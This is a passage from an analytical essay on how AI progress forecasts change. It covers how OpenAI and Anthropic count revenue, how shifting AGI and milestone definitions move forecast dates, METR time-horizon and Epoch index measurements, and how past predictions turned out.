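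The companies' revenue for 2025 and 2026 did not fall short of their forecasts, which suggests they did not inflate them to attract investors. Todd found that company leaders, unlike nearly everyone else, were slightly too optimistic about AI's progress, but that their companies' revenue forecasts for 2026 were too low. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030, on which investors now base the companies' valuations, have not yet been tested against actual revenue.

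OpenAI's cash forecasts are harder to explain as salesmanship, because a company gains nothing by telling investors that it will burn $179 billion when it had previously said $69 billion. That makes the increases in expected burn more believable than the increases in distant revenue. (OpenAI may have had an interest in making the burn sound manageable, in which case the true expectation was worse.)

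A company can also have reason to forecast too low, especially once missing a forecast can hurt its share price. Anthropic projected at least $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and earned $11.6 billion. If it keeps forecasting cautiously now that its shares trade publicly, later upward revisions will partly reflect forecasts it deliberately set low.

The record is also incomplete because it relies on leaks. Companies replace their internal projections more often than journalists see them, and people who leak forecasts during a funding round have a reason to pick the encouraging ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic cut a forecast in the spring and restored it in the summer, the public might never have learned of the cut.

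## When the thing being forecast changes

In late September 2026, OpenAI's investors and several news outlets believed the company's run-rate revenue was close to $70 billion. In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell after the news, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). The $20 billion difference came mainly from counting the same month's sales in two ways, not from a fall in sales.

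Reports disagree about where the higher figure came from. Reuters wrote that OpenAI itself had indicated it to investors, and its source said the gap arose mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. CNBC's source, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News (2026), also said that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* attributed the figure to investors, who had estimated $40 billion for August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and multiplied to get $68 billion. Growth of 70% in one month would have been extraordinary, so that percentage probably covered a longer period or a different measure of revenue.

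### A $100 sale under two methods

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains that both companies follow American accounting rules but count cloud sales differently. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud partners as revenue because it considers itself the main provider, and lists the partner's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, because it considers Microsoft the main provider.

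Suppose a customer spends $100 through a cloud partner:

| How the two companies split the $100 | Revenue under Anthropic's method | Revenue under OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Partner keeps $16, AI company gets $84 | $100 | $84 |
| Partner keeps $80, AI company gets $20 | $100 | $20 |

The 16% in the top row is roughly what Anthropic pays its partners, according to Reuters. The bottom row has the terms The Decoder gave for OpenAI's Azure sales in March 2026. The AI company ends up with the same money under either method, but its reported revenue can differ by a factor of five. The gap may have grown since then. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced in April that Microsoft would stop paying it a share of revenue. Unless another payment replaced that share, an Azure sale by Microsoft now adds nothing to OpenAI's total.

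Converting Anthropic to OpenAI's method makes little difference. Cloud partners accounted for about half of Anthropic's revenue last year, so removing their 16% would lower the total by about 8%, from a run rate of $65 billion in July to about $60 billion. Converting OpenAI to Anthropic's method raised its September figure by about 40%. Anthropic therefore comes out ahead if both companies count only their own share, and OpenAI comes out slightly ahead if both count the full price. (Anthropic's figure is two months older, so its real position in September was better than this.)

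The episode is not evidence that demand fell. OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter, so its run rates for July, August and September averaged $40 billion. If September's was $50 billion, the other two months averaged $35 billion. If September's had been $70 billion on the same basis, the other two would have averaged only $25 billion, less than the $27 billion implied by second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion.

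Reuters puts OpenAI's run rate at $20 billion at the start of the year. Going from $20 billion to $50 billion in nine months is 3.4-fold growth a year, the same as the trend Epoch AI measured early in 2026. Going to $70 billion would be 5.3-fold growth, but that comparison mixes the two methods. Investors who had made that comparison had a reason to lower their expectations. Still, if the $70 billion was calculated correctly, it is closer to what customers spend on OpenAI's models, while the $50 billion is a better guide to what OpenAI has available to pay for computing.

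Run rates differ in smaller ways too. The usual formula multiplies one month's revenue by 12, but The Decoder reports that both companies multiply four weeks' revenue by 13, with Anthropic handling subscriptions separately. For a 28-day month, the usual formula gives a figure 8% lower. When OpenAI's run rate reached $10 billion in June 2025, the company told CNBC that the figure excluded licensing income from Microsoft and one-off deals, according to BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI revenue run rate hits $10 Billion amid AI demand surge* (2025). One-off spending by customers can also distort a run rate. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks Anthropic's revenue announcements, mentions an anonymous report of a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits. That spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate if multiplied by 12.

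### Milestones and conditions

Forecasters of AI capabilities also change what they are measuring, and an analyst can sometimes work out which way this moves the date. Until late 2025, the AI Futures Project's main milestone was the *superhuman coder*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI as productive as all of an AI company's programmers would be together if each were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The group then switched to the Automated Coder, which only has to match the company's actual programmers working without AI, while using 5% of the company's computing power.

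Any superhuman coder would also be an Automated Coder, so a consistent forecaster cannot expect an Automated Coder to arrive later than a superhuman coder. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. That December, his median for an Automated Coder, the easier milestone, was mid-2032, so his views must have shifted later by at least two years.

Kokotajlo's record is harder to read. His median was 2028 for a superhuman coder in April 2025 and November 2027 for an Automated Coder in August 2026. That looks like a move earlier, but the easier milestone could account for all of it. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder and December 2031 for the superhuman coder, a difference of about a year. (This is a rough comparison, because the earlier date is the median of many simulations and the later one comes from a single run at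 median settings.)

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition can make a forecast date earlier but not later. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in that update, gave the Automated Coder a 50% chance by January 2029, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Suppose someone agreed with him but thought there was a 20% chance that governments or companies would deliberately delay the Automated Coder beyond 2035. Their overall probability would be 80% of Halstead's, so it would reach 50% when his reached 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between his figures puts that in August 2030, so dropping the condition would move the median 19 months later.

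Since some of the group's members had already been assuming the condition, nobody can say how much it affected the published dates.

Some conditions in LEAP's AGI question make the forecast date earlier, and others make it later. The question assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes the median expert's date about seven years earlier. It also requires most panelists to agree that AGI exists. This probably makes the date later, since people need time to try a system and argue about it, though an impressive product could also persuade them too soon. The Forecasting Research Institute also requires the system to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, which can only make the date later.

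LEAP's question requires the AI to outperform professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise as professionals become more productive with AI. But in a footnote to the same results, the institute describes the milestone as beating top human performance, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. An analyst who relied on the footnote's wording would wrongly conclude that LEAP's AGI was about as demanding as TED-AI.

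### A new version of a test

In January 2026, METR updated its time-horizon tests to version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53 (METR, 2026). This increased the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had tested with version 1.0.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
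|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old measurements for the earliest models. The trend since 2023 became steeper because METR's horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR called the new trend 20% more rapid. Its doubling time is about 20% shorter, so growth is 26% faster.

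Revising the measure matters a great deal for long extrapolations. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes under version 1.0 and 320 minutes under version 1.1. If the trends since 2023 continued from there, AI would reach tasks of one working year in 3.9 years under the old version and 3.1 years under the new one. A forecaster who switched versions would move the date about ten months earlier, even with no new models.

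In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier and listed the switch to METR's version 1.1 among its reasons. With that switch, METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 5.4 months to 4.3. Someone who read the doubling time off that trend would have made about the same cut as Kokotajlo (from 5.5 months to 4) and Lifland (to 4.5). The forecasters also had results from new models, which supported a fast trend, but part of their revision came from re-measuring old models.

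Whether this part counts as evidence is debatable. METR thinks the new tasks are better, and a better measurement of past progress is a good reason to change a forecast. But METR also says the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so version 1.1 probably measures a slightly different quantity. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks.

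The same tasks can give very different results under different rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, in the standard test, which erases the model's reasoning after every move. It scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both runs. A forecast of "the top score on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore be wrong by 37 points only because the forecaster and the grader assumed different rules.

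### What counts as AGI

The word "AGI" causes larger problems, because people can keep using it while changing its meaning. The definitions below include those described in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AGI has arrived, though experts remain divided* (2026) and The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026).

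| Who uses it | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's contract (2023) | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (2023) | Language models that can do things nobody directly trained them to do |
| AI Futures Project's model (2025) | AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation |
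| Lex Fridman, interviewing Jensen Huang (2026) | AI that can run a technology company worth over $1 billion |
| Demis Hassabis (2026) | A system with all the cognitive abilities that people have |
| LEAP (2026) | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, AGI had arrived by 2023, while LEAP's median expert expected it in 2050. Most of this 27-year gap comes from different definitions of AGI rather than different expectations of how fast AI will improve.

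For several years, a definition of AGI also had legal force. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, and Willison traces how the test for this changed. When OpenAI announced the partnership in 2019, its Charter already defined AGI, but too vaguely to settle a dispute. In December 2024 The Information revealed that the companies' 2023 agreement used the $100 billion profit test instead. A forecast of AGI in that sense was a forecast of profit. The reported wording required only the *ability* to generate the profits, which left room for argument. If the test required earned profits, OpenAI's models could have surpassed people at every job without reaching contractual AGI this decade, because OpenAI does not expect positive cash flow until 2030.

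Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 even after AGI, but the panel's verdict would end the companies' revenue sharing. Requiring the panel's approval could delay the official date of AGI but not bring it forward.

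OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI was no longer tied to a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). At the start of 2026, a declaration would still have gone to an expert panel, with money at stake. In April 2026, a forecast of when OpenAI would *announce* AGI should therefore have moved to an earlier date, even if the forecaster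 had learned nothing new about OpenAI's models.

### Lowering the bar or raising it

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and some evidence supports the suspicion that companies lower the bar to declare success. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted Fridman's billion-dollar definition and said that AGI had been achieved. He was thinking of successes like short-lived apps that attract millions of users, and he put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. He said again in September that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither he nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's results also did not settle whether Astra was AGI under its Charter, because Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of automating multi-step workflows.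 Days before the launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Other people think the bar has risen. Musser writes that the field used to redefine the boundary between people and machines after each advance, such as programs winning at chess and Go or the arrival of chatbots. Agüera y Arcas told him that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence. He thinks the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Hassabis says his definition has never changed. But hardly any human could pass the test he suggests, which is to train an AI only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Albert Einstein did.

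Adopting a stricter test for AGI can be reasonable. People may have chosen chess as a test because they thought only a generally intelligent machine could play it well, and then learned from chess programs that this was wrong. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says Astra's near-perfect score does not prove AGI because the real world lacks the benchmark's fixed rules. A forecaster who learns that passing a test does not prove general intelligence should change the test and record the change.

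Raising the bar for what counts as AGI makes forecast dates move later even if AI is advancing as expected, and lowering it makes them move earlier. Since some people have raised the bar while others have lowered it, an analyst can't correct a mixed collection of "AGI" dates by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. A test whose pass mark was fixed beforehand is safer. For example, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that an AI that completed at least eight would provide strong evidence of generality.

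People who believe that AGI has already arrived create another difficulty, because they have no future date to give. They were 22.3% of respondents in the Cybernews poll of October 2026. Assuming answers were spread evenly within each range, the median answer is about two and a half years away with them included and more than four years away without them. If improvements in AI convince more people that AGI exists, and a pollster leaves them out each time, the median could keep moving later.

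### Splitting a revision into its parts

The best remedy is to ask the old and new questions together for one round. The same people then answer both on the same day with the same information, so the gap between their answers measures the effect of the new definition. If F is the median date, then

F(new question, now) − F(old question, before) = [F(new, now) − F(old, now)] + [F(old, now) − F(old, before)].

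The first bracket is the effect of changing the definition. The second is a revision in the strict sense, which the analyst can split into three parts. Removing the dates that have already passed from the forecaster's old probabilities gives the effect of passing time. Applying the old method to the latest data gives the effect of new evidence, and applying the new method to the same data gives the effect of changing the method.

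In an invented example, a forecaster in January 2026 gives a milestone a 25% chance of being reached in each year from 2026 to 2029, so the median is the start of 2028. A year later, the forecaster has adopted a stricter milestone and a new model, and announces a median of the start of 2031.

| Milestone | Method | Information used | Median | Change in years | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Up to January 2026 | Start of 2028 | | |
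| Old | Old | Also that it did not arrive in 2026 | Mid-2028 | +0.5 | Passing time |
| Old | Old | All the news from 2026 | Start of 2028 | −0.5 | New evidence |
| Old | New | All the news from 2026 | Mid-2029 | +1.5 | Method |
| Stricter | New | All the news from 2026 | Start of 2031 | +1.5 | Definition |

Half of the three-year delay between the two published dates came from the stricter milestone, and the year's news about AI had moved the date earlier. Someone who saw only the two dates might conclude that AI progress had slowed.

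Only the part of the revision that comes from new evidence bears on whether AI has slowed down. A test of the forecaster for drift should also count the part that comes from the change of method. Together, the two parts move the forecast one year later. The method counts because adopting a new one is a change of mind, and if a forecaster's improvements to a model always moved the date in the same direction, the forecaster would have a predictable bias.

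The order of the steps can change the size of each part. Suppose the stricter milestone requires a time horizon four times as long, which takes two more doublings. If the old method assumes a doubling every four months and the new one every six, the stricter milestone adds 8 months under the old method and 12 under the new one. The analyst should either state the order used or calculate the parts in several orders and average the results.

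People who are asked both questions may adjust one answer to fit the other, so a pollster should vary the order of the questions or give some respondents only one of them. In a panel, the analyst should calculate the gap for each person before averaging, because the difference between the two medians may not match any one person's gap. The gap also won't stay constant. Two milestones that seem five years apart when both are distant may be only months apart if AI starts to improve quickly, so the old question is worth repeating now and then.

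AI Futures Project came close to this method in December 2025, when it ran its old milestone through its new model. At median settings, the April model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. (Another version of the April model had given September 2028, which would make the delay 3.25 years.) The group split the five-year difference as follows:

| Cause | Approximate delay |
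|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments treated as a separate input | 1 year |
| New estimates of other quantities, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The milestone was the same in both models, so none of this delay came from a change in definition. Only about 0.6 years clearly came from new evidence, namely that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the April model predicted. The projected slowdown in computing and staff may also partly reflect new evidence. But most of the rest came from correcting the model, which had a bug and didn't account for software improvements getting harder to find. Some newspapers treated the new dates as news about AI, although the change came mostly from these corrections.

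METR made a similar comparison for its tests because it had changed both its testing software and its tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and old tasks, 270 minutes with the new software and old tasks, and 320 minutes with the new software and new tasks. Changing the software therefore lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and changing the tasks raised it by 50, although random variation between runs accounts for some of each change.

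OpenAI could prevent another misunderstanding about its revenue by publishing a few months' figures under both methods. Analysts could then convert the older figures, but they would need a new conversion rate whenever the share of sales through cloud partners changed.

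## Whether measured progress slowed down

Measured AI progress did not slow down in 2025, when forecasters moved some AI dates later. METR and Epoch AI measured new models throughout the year, and their results show that progress continued at least as fast as its earlier trend, though more slowly than some forecasters had hoped.

### Time horizons

To build its time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes their average successful time as the length of each task. (Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.) An AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form,

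chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ),

where H is the 50% time horizon and k measures how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The doubling time comes from a straight line through the logarithms of successive models' horizons, plotted against their release dates.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. In an August post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Using a new set of tasks, METR later estimated 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By this measure, AI improved faster than before in the same year that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt moved their dates later.

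Greenblatt was unsure about his own figure because the fast pace of 2025 could have come from a single jump with OpenAI's o3 in April, followed by slower progress. The horizons METR published in January 2026 can be used to check this. The table gives the doubling time between pairs of models on METR's old and new tasks.

| Models compared | Period in 2025 | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
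| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | February–April | 68 days | 50 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | April–August | 204 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | August–November | 102 days | 188 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | February–November | 115 days | 113 days |

In August 2025, only the old tasks were available, and they showed progress since o3 continuing at the historical rate, as Greenblatt suspected. On the new tasks, progress over the same four months looks much faster, and the slowdown comes in the autumn instead. Neither result is reliable over such short periods, because the estimates are so imprecise. GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks, for example, was 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480. Over the full nine months, the two sets of tasks agree almost exactly, and both give a doubling time well under 210 days.

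The choice of success rate can also create an apparent slowdown. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that the model had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. In the formula above, these two horizons imply a k of about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length cut the model's odds of success by a third. Someone who followed only the 80% horizon would have thought progress had stalled. In May 2026, METR credited an early version of Anthropic's Mythos with an 80% horizon of over three hours.

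Critics object that METR's tasks don't resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, that they involve no cooperation, and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also objects that METR's sample of people is small and unrepresentative. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

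These are strong objections to reading a two-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-hour job, but they matter less for whether progress slowed. If horizons on real work were always a tenth as long as on METR's tasks, they would still double at the same rate. The trend is misleading only if that ratio changes, and Naam believes it has. In OpenAI's data on its staff's work, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But those data begin after the delays of 2025, so they can't show whether progress on real work had slowed by then.

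### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In a common version, which Epoch AI uses for a related mathematics index, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

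1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside explainer, points out, this makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models link the tests together. The scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models also started about 5 points above the old trend, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

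The best public model scored 126.2 at the end of 2023, 142.7 at the end of 2024 and 155.1 at the end of 2025. The gain fell from 16.5 points in 2024 to 12.4 in 2025. This is not clear evidence of a slowdown, because 2024 included the one-off jump and the best score had not risen between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of that year. The 2025 gain was still about twice the old annual rate. The difference between the two years' gains is also smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone (a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1).

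Measured progress slowed only once, between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, when the best score rose by 3.2 points, a rate of less than 7 points a year. Several of the delays date from those months or shortly afterwards, so forecasters may have noticed the slowdown. By October the best model was about 2 points below the trend, or eight weeks behind it. That was within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, but near the bottom. GPT-5.2 Pro had closed the gap by mid-December.

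The index is limited by which benchmarks people build and which skills companies train for. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the three measures that sped up covered mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error. The fourth, an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had just one year of results from before reasoning models. Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is therefore good evidence about programming and mathematics but weaker evidence about other skills.

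### What the delays of 2025 reflected

Greenblatt had thought that greatly scaling up training by trial and error might raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

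The passage of time can't explain much of the first change. Even if he had given full automation a 2% chance of arriving in the first eight months of 2025, its failure to arrive would have lowered the 25% by only 1.5 percentage points. The rest of the drop came mostly because the faster trend he had thought possible did not appear. He calculated that horizons would have to double every 96 days to reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, but he expected them to double every 170 days.

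Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates for several reasons, described earlier, and most of the largest delay came from corrections to their forecasting model. They too had expected very fast progress, so the delays partly reflected progress that was slower than expected, along with better forecasting models and the passage of time. The delays are not evidence that AI was improving more slowly than before.

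### Testing for a break in the trend

A lull like the one in 2025 always raises the question of whether the trend has changed or the latest results are just noise. A simple test fits a line that can bend at a date T:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T) + error.

The rate of progress is b before T and b + c afterwards. Progress has slowed if c is reliably negative and sped up if it is reliably positive. To detect a one-off jump as well, the analyst adds a term that is 0 before T and 1 afterwards.

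October 2025 is a good date to test because METR's study of Anthropic used it as the end of the slower period. Fitting this line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data, which run to June 2026, gives 12.5 points a year up to GPT-5 Pro's release that month and 17.0 afterwards. The change of 4.5 has a standard error of 2.2, so t is 2.0, just short of the 2.2 needed for significance at the 5% level. Progress in public models had probably sped up, but 13 data points are too few to be sure.

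METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models, and estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate. METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

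An analyst who tries every possible T and keeps the best one will find breaks too often, because random scatter nearly always makes some date look special and the usual threshold assumes a date chosen in advance. Epoch AI's April report reduced this risk by testing predictions. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall on the three measures that had sped up. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the date and shape of the change remain uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the ECI's acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

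### How a saturated benchmark imitates a break

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it. Suppose that a model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and that every question on a test has a difficulty b of 0 and an a of 1. As ability rises from −3 to 3, the formula for the ECI gives these scores:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
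| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain in points | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

A break test on these scores would find an acceleration and then a slowdown, even though ability rose at a constant rate. Converting scores to ability removes these false changes as long as models still get a fair number of questions wrong. Near the top of the scale, the result can depend on a few badly written questions.

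Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, may have flattened partly because models were nearing the highest score possible. The best model reached 81% at the end of 2025, and all the models Epoch AI had tested solved only 87% of the problems between them. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, which would lower the highest possible score, but not to 81%.

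Time horizons become unreliable in a different way. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 16 months of progress at METR's estimate of the growth rate since 2023. A forecaster who relied on the 12-hour estimate could see an acceleration that didn't happen. If a later model then scored about the same, the forecaster could mistake the limits of the test for a slowdown. METR now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

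Estimates in this range also depend more on the fitted curve. METR (2026) calculated that capping task length at eight hours would alone lower the 50% horizon by 10–15%. An analyst should therefore test for a break on a measure that still contains many unsolved tasks, and check whether the break remains when results near the ceiling are left out.

### Forecasts that have come due

Measured progress can also be compared with what people said beforehand. The largest early record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions in 2022 and tried to change one another's minds. Thirty-eight questions have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had given low probabilities to what AI then achieved:

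| What AI was tested on | Experts' probability of the outcome | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who underestimated language models would have missed all four, so these mistakes are not independent. But the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. A simple rule that extended the current trend did better than the individual forecasters.

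The 2025 AI Digest survey drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. They were unusually confident in AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
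| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low by 13 points on OSWorld and by 20 on Cybench, and too high by 7 on SWE-bench Verified. They also underestimated revenue by almost half. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. Based on the figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement, so many had less far to extrapolate than the table suggests.

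The survey's respondents overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which was in software engineering. That may help explain why forecasters who expected AI to automate AI research through coding found 2025 disappointing, even though AI roughly met or exceeded the respondents' forecasts on other tests. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate across the whole survey. An accurate forecast of next year's scores is therefore little evidence of whose AGI date is right.

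LEAP's broader panel forecast some of the same measures, and its forecasts were much too low. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. But the AI Digest group had correctly forecast a score above 32% for the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

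LEAP's forecasts of time horizons show what went wrong in more detail. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours and asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos.

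Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 255 days would mean a doubling every 216 days. The experts' forecast therefore matched the trend since 2019 almost exactly, as if the faster trend of the previous two years would not last. With METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours. Todd predicted 6 hours, and in October he considered that prediction on track.

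### Todd's review

Todd's October 2026 review covers the widest range of forecasters. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and allowing six to 18 months for their six-month predictions to come true would have worked well.

He also graded his own forecasts. Of the rough figures in his March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, he judged about three to be on track and three or four too slow. Three of his formal LEAP forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the two that missed were much too slow. He says his forecasts were too slow partly because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small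 step, when at the bottom of the scale it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

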